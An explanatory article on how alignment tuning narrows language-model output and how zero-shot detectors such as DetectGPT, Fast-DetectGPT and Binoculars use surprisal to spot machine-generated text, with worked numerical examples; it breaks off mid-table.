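# How alignment tuning changes the detectability of machine-generated text

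## What does it take to tell machine text from human text?

Machine-generated text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a binary classification that labels machine text 1 and human text 0. Interest in detectors surged after the release of ChatGPT, mostly because of worry about disinformation, spam and academic cheating. In the studies that the survey collects, unaided readers do only slightly better than chance.

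Many automatic detectors use the probabilities that a language model assigns to words, and those probabilities depend on the model's training. Developers first train the model to predict text from a large collection, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This later training, called alignment tuning, changes which words the model produces and how predictable they are, so it can also change how easily a detector separates the model's output from human writing.

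### How a model picks the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next token.

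Always picking the most likely token is simpler than sampling, but it produces generic, repetitive text. When a model samples from the raw probabilities, each rare token is unlikely, but there are so many that odd ones appear often enough to spoil sentences. Common settings therefore shift some probability towards the likelier tokens before sampling.

A model can run the same computation on text it did not write. Given a student's essay, for example, it computes a probability for each token the student used. A model used this way is called a scoring model, and it is often not the model whose text the detector is trying to identify.

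### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, given everything before it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and each further halving adds one. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.) Take the sentence "The soup was cold." and some invented probabilities:

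| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| soup | 1/128 | 7 bits |
| was | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| cold | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| . | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The total is 15 bits over five tokens, a mean of 3. Perplexity is 2 raised to the mean surprisal, here 2³ = 8. Jurafsky and Martin explain it as a branching factor: the sentence is as hard to predict as one in which every token came from eight equally likely options. If "cold" is replaced with a more predictable word, "hot", with a probability of 1/2, the total drops to 12 bits, the mean to 2.4 and the perplexity to about 5.3, a reduction of about a third. Perplexities from two scoring models are comparable only if both models split text into tokens in the same way.

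Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. Suppose that after "The soup was" the model gives "hot" a probability of 1/2, "good" 1/4, "thick" 1/8, and "cold" and "salty" 1/16 each. The entropy is the sum of each word's surprisal weighted by its probability, which is about 1.9 bits. This is the average surprisal of words sampled from the model at this position. "Cold" has a surprisal of 4 bits, well above that average.

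### How developers turn a predictor into an assistant

Pretraining, the first stage, uses an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. At each position, training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, which lowers the average surprisal of the training text under the model. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. It might follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both.

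Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but changes the data. The model trains on instructions with example answers, and typically only the answer counts towards the objective, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). The example answers can come from another model. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) used two datasets, and in one of them the answers came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

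Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters rank several responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r so that the difference between two scores predicts which response raters prefer. In the usual formula, the chance that raters prefer response 1 to response 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), so a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to increase the reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reference as typically the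 base model, while Xu and Zubiaga used the supervised fine-tuned model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It rests on an exact solution to the RLHF objective: the best tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Take two answers that were equally likely before tuning, one of them a single reward point better. With β at 0.5 the better answer ends up about 7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1 it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. The formula also works in reverse, recovering the reward from the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and this lets developers train on the preference pairs directly. (Liu and colleagues turn the same ratio into a detector.)

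A more recent addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a maths problem or writes code, a program checks the answer or runs tests, and attempts that pass earn a reward. No rater judges the prose, so the effect on wording is harder to predict from the objective alone. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) includes RLVR models among eight variants of OLMo-3-7B, an open model family with public checkpoints from every stage of training. Such families are valuable here because most developers publish only the finished assistant or, at best, the assistant and its base model.

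### Tools for tracing a text

Provenance tools help establish where a text came from. They differ most in what they require from the generator, the model that wrote the text.

A zero-shot detector runs the text through a scoring model, computes a statistic of the token probabilities and compares it with a threshold. It needs no labelled training examples, but someone still has to set the threshold. Ideally the scoring model would be the generator, but the generator is often unknown, or its owner keeps the probabilities private, so the detector has to use a stand-in. Liu and colleagues point out that this lowers accuracy. *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which tests detectors under realistic conditions, used GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model, to score text from GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM-2-bison, Claude-instant and Llama-2-70b.

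Trained classifiers learn from labelled human and machine texts. They don't need access to the generator's probabilities, only samples of its output or similar text, though their performance depends a good deal on how similar that text is. In DetectRL, a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa had an F1 score of 99.75 out of 100 on the subject areas it had trained on, but 83 on unfamiliar ones. F1 combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Trained classifiers and zero-shot methods can overlap. For example, Basani and Chen's detector, DivEye, is a small classifier that trains on nine statistics of surprisal.

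Watermarking requires the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. The operator embeds a statistical pattern in the text during generation, and someone with the secret key can check for it later. Text from an unmarked model has no such pattern, so Xu and Zubiaga left watermarks out of their experiments.

The most direct way to identify machine text is to look it up in a record of model outputs. A provider stores what its model produced, or a compact fingerprint of it, and searches the archive for a suspicious text. This method doesn't depend on the text's statistical properties, but the provider must keep logs of its users' conversations and let others query them. It also covers only that provider's models.

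### What a detector's score is worth

Zero-shot detectors and trained classifiers usually output a number, and someone has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. The true positive rate is the share of machine texts above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts above it, so lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On text from plain prompts, Wu and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.994 for trained classifiers and 0.777 for zero-shot detectors.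 AUROC also depends on text length. DivEye's is 0.62 on fragments of 10 tokens and 0.88 at 256, as one would expect of any method that averages over tokens.

Researchers like AUROC because it doesn't require them to choose a threshold, but a teacher using a detector needs one. Suppose a machine wrote 50 of 1,000 essays (5%). A detector that catches 90% of machine texts with a false positive rate of 1% flags 45 of the 50 machine essays and nine or ten of the 950 human ones. About 83% of the flags are correct, so roughly one accused student in six is innocent. If the false positive rate rises to 5%, the detector flags about 47 innocent students along with the 45 guilty ones. Flags are also less reliable when machine text is rarer. If a machine wrote only 1% of the essays, the detector would produce nine correct flags and about ten wrong ones, even at the original false positive rate.

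AUROC can hide all of this. A detector could score one human text in twenty as more machine-like than every machine text, perhaps because those writers are unusually formulaic, and score all the other human texts as less machine-like than every machine text. Its AUROC would be a high 0.95, yet it would catch no machine text at any threshold that flags fewer than 5% of human texts.

Real detectors show the same gap in a less extreme form. On one test set in *DetectAnyLLM* (2025), a detector called ImBD had an AUROC of 0.91 and caught 52% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%. At those rates, it would flag 26 of the 1,000 essays correctly and 47 or 48 wrongly, so nearly two in three flags would be false. The true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate is therefore more useful than AUROC to anyone who means to act on a flag, but many papers lead with AUROC.

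A false positive rate measured on one group of writers does not carry over to another. Basani and Chen tested three detectors on English essays by native speakers of German and Spanish. Accuracy ranged from 68% for Binoculars, a well-known zero-shot detector, to 82% for DivEye, and all three did worst on beginners' essays, probably because beginners stick to common words and simple constructions, which have low surprisal whoever writes them.

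### Where tuning comes in

Many zero-shot detectors look for low surprisal. Basani and Chen used GPT-2 to score 200 human essays and 200 essays by GPT-4-Turbo, a much newer and larger model. The machine essays clustered at lower mean surprisal, and their surprisal varied less from token to token.

*Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) attributes the low surprisal to training on human text, which encourages a model to reproduce the common patterns in its data. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that matched the probabilities of human writing exactly would produce text just as surprising as human text if tokens were sampled directly from those probabilities. Better prediction brings a model closer to that match. Other possible causes of the low surprisal are errors in the model's fit, sampling settings that favour likely tokens, and tuning.

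The soup example shows how tuning could do it. If tuning raised the probability of "hot" from 1/2 to 7/8 and left 1/32 for each of the other four words, the entropy at that position would fall from 1.9 bits to 0.8. A detector that scores text with the untuned base model would also measure a drop there, from an average surprisal of 1.9 bits for the base model's own choices to 1.3 for the tuned model's. Over a few hundred tokens, differences of that size would be easy to measure.

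The claim under examination is therefore that tuned text is easier to detect because it is less surprising. The causal part of that claim needs separate evidence. Xu and Zubiaga compared Llama-7B's output before and after RLHF and found the post-RLHF text easier to detect, but they attributed this to length and repetition.

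## How does alignment tuning narrow what a model writes?

In the soup example, tuning raised the probability of "hot", which was already the base model's most likely word. The training objective does not guarantee this. If raters preferred an unusual word instead, the tuned model's text would have a higher surprisal under the base model. The formula for the optimum of preference tuning shows how the effect depends on what raters reward.

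### The optimum of preference tuning

Fix a prompt and let y stand for any possible answer. Write π₀(y) for the probability of y under the reference model, π(y) for its probability under the model in training, and r(y) for its reward. The RLHF objective, average reward minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, is then:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two parts. Subtracting the penalty is the same as adding β times the entropy of the tuned model π and β times the average log-probability of its answers under the reference model. This rewards varied answers, but also answers that were likely before tuning.

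To find the best π, note that r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, makes them a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Training can't change Z, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when π equals π*. So the best tuned model is π*, the solution that DPO relies on.

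Because Z is the same for every answer, only differences in reward matter. A lead of β reward points multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e, about 2.7. A small β therefore concentrates probability on the best-scoring answers, and as β approaches zero, all of it goes to the top-scoring answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the maximisation of expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that with the penalty in place, every answer that was possible before tuning keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This guarantee is weak, because an answer 22,000 times less likely than its rival is still possible but will almost never appear.

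If the reference is a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model rather than the base model, the formula covers only the change made after SFT. *Alignment Imprint* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which builds a detector on the log-ratio of tuned to base probability, treats SFT as a reweighting of the same form, with a hidden quality score in place of r/β. This is an idealisation, since SFT only trains the model to imitate examples.

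### A worked example

Suppose the base model is the reference and assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four continuations, A to D, whose reward/β values are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying each probability by e raised to its reward/β value gives weights of 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to about 4.07. Dividing each weight by this total gives tuned probabilities of about 0.73, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02.

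The entropy falls from 1.85 bits to 1.14. The output's average surprisal under the base model falls less, from 1.85 bits to 1.50, and could never drop below 1.32, the base model's surprisal for A. A detector that scores text with the base model would measure the 1.50 bits.

Now reverse the rewards, so that raters like the unlikely continuations best:

| Case | Reward/β for A, B, C, D | Tuned probabilities | Entropy | Surprisal under the base model |
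| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tuning | – | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.85 bits | 1.85 bits |
| Raters prefer likely text | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.73, 0.20, 0.05, 0.02 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| The same, with β halved | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Raters prefer unlikely text | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.27, 0.37 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| The same, with β halved | 0, 0, 2, 4 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.19, 0.71 | 1.21 | 2.96 |

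With the rewards reversed, surprisal under the base model rises to 2.40 bits. The tuned model's entropy also rises a little, because the rewards raise the probabilities of C and D to about those of A and B. Halving β lowers the entropy to 1.21 bits, well below the base model's, but raises the surprisal to 2.96. So a tuned model can be narrower than its base model and still write text that the base model predicts badly. Tuning lowers surprisal only when raters tend to prefer text that was already likely under the base model.

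### Do raters prefer predictable text?

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that human raters favor typical text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. It cites psychological findings that familiar, easily processed text strikes people as truer and better. In its model, the reward is an answer's real usefulness plus a constant, α, times the answer's log-probability under the base model. The optimal tuned model then raises the base probability to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the base model.

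When continuations are equally useful, the tuned model favors the more typical ones. If A to D are all equally useful and α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the tuned probabilities are about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Entropy falls to 1.56 bits, and surprisal under the base model falls to 1.65 bits.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability per token was also rated more helpful. α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as its advantage in log-probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

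Even when two answers are equally correct, raters may prefer the more probable one because it is clearer or better organised rather than because it is conventional. The same problem affects a broader test in *Verbalized Sampling*, which covers five base models and four preference datasets. The base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. These rates are all above chance, but they may partly reflect base models assigning higher probability to better answers.

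The size of the effect on a tuned model is even less certain. The exponent in the formula applies to the probability of a whole answer, but α was estimated from a per-token average. Using an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 without correcting for this gives an exponent of 6.7, which would leave little besides the most typical answers. With the correction, the exponent is about 1.03 for a 200-token answer. At that size, typicality bias would probably explain only part of the narrowing measured in tuned models.

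Asking a model to name a US state is a good way to test how varied its answers are when many are equally correct. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 answers each from GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models' answers were concentrated on a few states, much more than state names are in a large collection of web text. Outsiders can't check whether those states were already the most common answers before tuning without access to the base models.

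### Three meanings of diversity

Studies of this narrowing use the word "diversity" for at least three things:

- Variety between answers is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another.
- Token entropy is how open the model's choice is at each step within an answer.
- Range of style is how much the model's manner of writing changes from one prompt to the next.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes diversity in token predictions from diversity in whole outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently. The two kinds of diversity can even move in opposite directions. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three versions of a model with increasing amounts of SFT, tested on maths problems. Token entropy fell from 0.281 to 0.184 and then to 0.024. The benefit of extra attempts, a rough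 sign of variety between answers, rose from 13.7 to 15.3 percentage points, then fell to 11.2.

A detector usually has only one text, so it can't measure variety between answers. Token entropy matters more for detection because it is the average surprisal of a model's output under that same model.

### Entropy at each token

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured token entropy in base and tuned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, on tasks ranging from exam questions to news and stories. It reports the results as a branching factor, which is 2 raised to the average entropy in bits. The branching factor of the base models was often two to five times that of the tuned models, a difference of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where tuning in some cases cut the branching factor from 12 to 1.2, equivalent to a drop in entropy from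 3.6 bits to 0.3.

The gap is smaller when the task already leaves the model little choice. On science exam questions, with worked examples in the prompt and a sampling setting that favoured likely tokens, Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its tuned version 1.28.

Low entropy also has a cause unrelated to tuning. The branching factor tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model continued. The range of likely next tokens evidently narrows as a model conditions on its own text, and tuning lowers the whole curve and steepens its early part. A tuned model that writes longer answers could therefore have a lower average entropy because of their length alone,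 which is a reason to take seriously Xu and Zubiaga's point that length made their post-RLHF text easier to detect.

Preference tuning, the stage that the formula describes, often narrows a model's output less than SFT does. In one set of models that Yang and colleagues tested on story writing, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training with either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, reduced it only to 2.17. SFT also had the larger effect in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, with a drop of 42.3% against 20.5% for DPO. But in the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, with a drop of 25.6% against 14.9% for SFT, so neither stage consistently narrows output more.

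Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's probabilities are already concentrated on a few continuations. They tested this by having the base version of Llama-3-70B write most of an answer, with a small tuned model supplying a word wherever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the branching factor dropped soon afterwards. If the same thing happens in ordinary tuning, much of a tuned model's text after the opening should be predictable to its base model, and surprisal under the base model should fall along with the entropy. Although the experiment shows that a few words can produce the narrowing, it doesn't show that tuning works this way.

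### Variety between answers

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of how much a model's answers differ from one another. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, both after SFT and after RLHF. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike in both wording and meaning, with meaning compared using sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Neither did initial tests on general instructions, possibly because the measures suit short outputs. Because the study compares RLHF with SFT, it also doesn't capture any variety already lost during SFT.

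Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 family from the base model through each stage of tuning, with 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. By the end, variety in meaning had fallen to 38% of the base model's level in Think, the reasoning version, and 34% in Instruct, the ordinary assistant. Nearly all of Think's loss came during SFT, which used example answers from just two other models. Instruct, trained on a broader set of examples, lost less than Think during SFT and more during DPO.

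On story prompts, the score for variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, while the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned model told much the same story in different words. The base model's low score for word variety may partly reflect repetitive text, since Karouzos and colleagues sampled it at a more conservative setting than its developers recommend. A loss of variety between answers therefore does not prove that the words themselves have become more predictable.

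Some of the variety lost in tuning came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding benchmark, 57–64% on maths, and 83% on a test of following format instructions. An AI judge also rated the tuned models' stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, which suggests that the base model is a poor standard for good writing and that not all of its variety is worth recovering.

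Other models show similar losses. In *Verbalized Sampling*, a measure of variety in meaning fell from 22.5% in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 base model to 5.3% after DPO. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found highly similar answers to open-ended prompts across many model families and sizes. But tuning doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can be either less or more varied than the data they are meant to match, and that SFT can bring them closer to it in both cases. In Olmo 3, for example, Instruct's SFT began from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety.

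The exponential formula predicts these measurements poorly. A higher β should keep the tuned model closer to its reference and preserve more variety, yet when Kirk and colleagues raised it, summaries of the same post became less varied. Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty. On average, these kept 93% of the base model's variety in meaning, though they were much less accurate than the fully tuned models. Both results are consistent with the formula, which describes the outcome of perfect optimisation. Real training stops short of that, and a reward for correct answers doesn't favour one correct wording over another. β alone is therefore not enough to predict how narrow a finished model will be.

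### Range of style

There is less evidence on range of style. Kirk and colleagues studied it by comparing one summary from each of many posts. RLHF summaries were slightly more alike than SFT summaries, but the gap was much larger among summaries of the same post. The reward model can't be the whole cause, because when the researchers drew 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward, the results were about as varied across posts as ordinary SFT output, or more so, in both wording and meaning. Something in the reinforcement learning itself seems to have narrowed the output.

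These measures capture style only indirectly. Summaries of different posts differ in meaning because the posts do, even when their style is the same. A count of distinct word sequences will detect a stock phrase but not a habit of writing sentences of the same length. Such habits may matter more to trained classifiers than to zero-shot detectors, because a classifier can learn any feature its machine-written examples share, even one that doesn't lower surprisal.

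## How do zero-shot detectors use surprisal?

Zero-shot detectors differ in the score they compute from token probabilities. The earliest methods measured how surprising the text was. Later methods measure whether the text is more or less surprising than the scoring model's own probabilities predict, which is a much better indicator of whether a machine wrote it.

### Average log-likelihood

The simplest score is the average log-probability of the tokens:

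L(x) = (1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A text's average log-likelihood is its mean surprisal with the sign reversed, so a high value suggests machine text. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe it in *DetectGPT* as the most common zero-shot method. They generated news articles, Wikipedia passages and stories with five base models and used each model to score its own output. Log-likelihood alone had an average AUROC of 0.83 on news, 0.82 on Wikipedia passages and 0.95 on stories.

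This score is less reliable because surprisal depends on genre and subject as well as on who wrote the text. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports the mean surprisal of Czech texts under a small base model, Llama 3.2 1B. Extracts from a national corpus averaged 3.30, and GPT-4o's imitations of them averaged 2.14. But thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34. A threshold halfway between the corpus extracts and their imitations would wrongly flag most of those abstracts.

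### Token rank

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, looked at each token's position in the scoring model's list of candidates. The likeliest token has rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on:

rank(xₜ) = 1 + the number of tokens more probable than xₜ at that position

GLTR colours a word green if it ranks in the top 10 of a language model's predictions, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple below that. Machine-generated text tends to be mostly green and yellow. The tool was meant for human readers, and 35 students told real from generated text with 54% accuracy without the colours and 72% with them.

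Using a word's rank partly corrects for how many words could plausibly come next. The likeliest word has rank 1 whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.1, although its surprisal is much higher in the second case. On texts from three human and three machine sources, a simple classifier using the share of words in each colour band had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for one using average probability. Later zero-shot detectors need no training because they average the logarithm of the rank instead. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests on news, this raised the average AUROC from 0.83 to 0.87.

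Rank also discards information about how much the words' probabilities differ. The second most likely word has rank 2 whether it is almost as probable as the first or a hundred times less probable. The method also assumes that generators choose mostly from the top of the list, which was safe for the study's GPT-2 samples because they were generated with settings that favour likely tokens. The study also found that human writers use low-ranked words even where the scoring model's entropy is low. This finding proved more durable, and later detectors rely on the same comparison between the word a writer chose and how uncertain the scoring model was at that point.

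### DetectGPT

DetectGPT compares a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model, T5, fills in blanks. The detector removes two-word spans until about 15% of the words are gone, has T5 fill the gaps, and repeats this around 100 times. It then computes

d(x) = log p(x) − the average of log p(x̃) over the altered copies x̃

and divides the result by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities. If a passage has a log-probability of −300 and its copies average −320, the difference is 20. Since the copies keep the passage's subject and most of its wording, an unusual subject lowers both terms and largely cancels out.

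The method rests on the hypothesis that text sampled from a model tends to lie near a local peak in that model's log-probability, so most small rewrites make it less probable. Human text should show no such pattern, and a rewrite may raise or lower its probability. Mitchell and colleagues show that d approximates the curvature of the log-probability function around the passage, which is why the paper calls the method "probability curvature".

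The best-known result concerns news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a base model with 20 billion parameters. DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for log-rank, the best earlier zero-shot method, and 0.77 for plain likelihood. GPT-NeoX generated the articles by continuing the first 30 tokens of real ones, sampling from its raw probabilities, and it also served as the scoring model, so the test involved no alignment tuning. Since even plain likelihood did much better than chance, any account of the effect of tuning has to start from a base model that was already detectable.

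DetectGPT did less well in other tests. Its AUROC was only 0.79 on GPT-NeoX's Wikipedia passages, and on GPT-NeoX's stories it scored 0.93, slightly below log-rank's 0.95. Its accuracy also fell when the scoring model was not the generator. The method is slow because it scores 100 copies of every passage.

### Fast-DetectGPT

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the need for rewritten copies. Their method leaves the passage as it is and, at each position, compares the actual token with others that a model might have put there. Write p for the scoring model and q for the model that supplies the alternatives. The score is

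d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ is the log-probability that the alternatives would have on average:

μ = Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) log p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and σ is the standard deviation of the alternatives' total log-probability. Fast-DetectGPT usually estimated μ and σ from 10,000 random samples, but the exact sums give almost identical accuracy. Each model reads the passage only once. On one set of news articles, DetectGPT took about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT about four minutes, a 340-fold speed-up.

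When p and q are the same model, −μ is the total entropy over the passage, so the numerator is the expected surprisal minus the actual surprisal. Neither term works nearly as well alone. Across five base models and three kinds of text, with each model scoring its own output, likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.87 and entropy 0.50, no better than guessing. Fast-DetectGPT, which combines them, averaged 0.99.

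Fast-DetectGPT's gain over plain likelihood was largest on stronger base models. When Llama 13B and Llama 2 13B scored their own news articles and Wikipedia passages, likelihood had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.66, while Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95. The token probabilities still contained plenty of evidence that plain likelihood missed.

Bao and colleagues report average scores near 3 for machine text and near 0 for human text. But when text is sampled from a model's raw probabilities, its surprisal equals the model's entropy on average. If that model is used as both p and q, the numerator should average zero for machine text, and detection would depend on human text being more surprising than expected. A clearly positive average for machine text must come from a departure from this ideal case, such as sampling settings that favour likely tokens, scoring with a different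 model, or tuning.

Most users don't have access to the generator's probabilities, so Bao and colleagues also tested two small open models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, as q and p. Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.96 on text from ChatGPT and 0.91 on text from GPT-4, compared with 0.82 and 0.62 for DetectGPT. It detected 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false positive rate of 1%.

Its AUROC was lower on GPT-3, an older model without ChatGPT's tuning, at 0.87. The gap was wider for likelihood alone, which scored 0.75 on GPT-3 and 0.94 on ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning and RLHF had pushed ChatGPT towards high-probability tokens. The comparison can't confirm this, because GPT-3 continued the openings of existing texts while ChatGPT followed chat instructions.

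Fast-DetectGPT needs the probability of every possible token, which companies seldom reveal. *Glimpse* (2024) keeps the same formula but estimates the missing part of the distribution, so a proprietary model can serve as the scoring model.

### Binoculars

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, also use two models, but divide where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts:

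B(x) = log PPL(x) / log X-PPL(x)

The numerator is the log of the text's perplexity, in other words its mean surprisal under the scoring model p. The denominator is the log of the "cross-perplexity", the mean surprisal that tokens drawn from q would have under p:

log X-PPL(x) = −(1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) log p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Binoculars divides a text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which is the same sum as Fast-DetectGPT's μ with the sign changed and averaged over tokens. A low ratio means the text is less surprising than the alternatives a model would predict, which suggests machine text. Human text scores around 1, and "Spotting LLMs with Binoculars" sets its general threshold at 0.901.

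In the standard version, q is the base model Falcon-7B and p is its tuned counterpart, Falcon-7B-Instruct. Using one model for both roles also works, but less well. When the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Falcon-7B on instructions and used it as the second model, detection improved almost steadily as they tuned it more.

Hans and colleagues use the share of machine texts caught at a false positive rate of 0.01% as their main measure, rather than AUROC. At that rate, Binoculars caught 95% of ChatGPT's news articles, while perplexity from the same Falcon models caught 65% and cross-perplexity 4%. The true false positive rate could be several times higher than 0.01%, because the news test had only 2,500 human articles. A rate of 0.01% would be a quarter of an article, so the threshold is one that flags none of them.

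### Why expected surprisal matters

Hans and colleagues call the main difficulty with perplexity the "capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the request, but a detector that processes the answer without the request measures a high surprisal because the subject is so unusual.

An invented example shows how the later scores deal with this. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a story about an owl who runs a bakery. We can compare three words from the story, "warm acorn bread", with three from a customer's complaint about a cup of tea, "weak and lukewarm".

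In the complaint, the scoring model is fairly confident at each position, giving one word a probability of 1/2 and eight others 1/16 each. The customer's words have probabilities of 1/16, 1/2 and 1/16, so their surprisals are 4, 1 and 4 bits, a mean of 3. At each position, half the probability is on a word with a surprisal of 1 bit and half is on words with a surprisal of 4 bits, so the expected surprisal is 2.5 bits.

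In the story, the next word is much harder for the scoring model to predict. The model assigns eight words a probability of 1/16 each and another 64 words 1/128 each, for an expected surprisal of 5.5 bits. The chatbot always chooses one of the eight likelier words, so each of its words has a surprisal of 4 bits.

Suppose Fast-DetectGPT uses the same model to supply the alternatives. The standard deviation is 1.5 bits per word in both texts, or about 2.6 bits over three words. The score is the expected surprisal minus the actual surprisal, divided by this standard deviation, so the complaint scores (7.5 − 9) / 2.6 ≈ −0.6 and the story scores (16.5 − 12) / 2.6 ≈ 1.7. For Binoculars, suppose the second model gives the likelier group of words a total probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5. The expected surprisal then becomes 2.8 bits per word for the complaint and 5.8 for the story.

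| Score | Complaint (human) | Story (machine) | Which looks more machine-like? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
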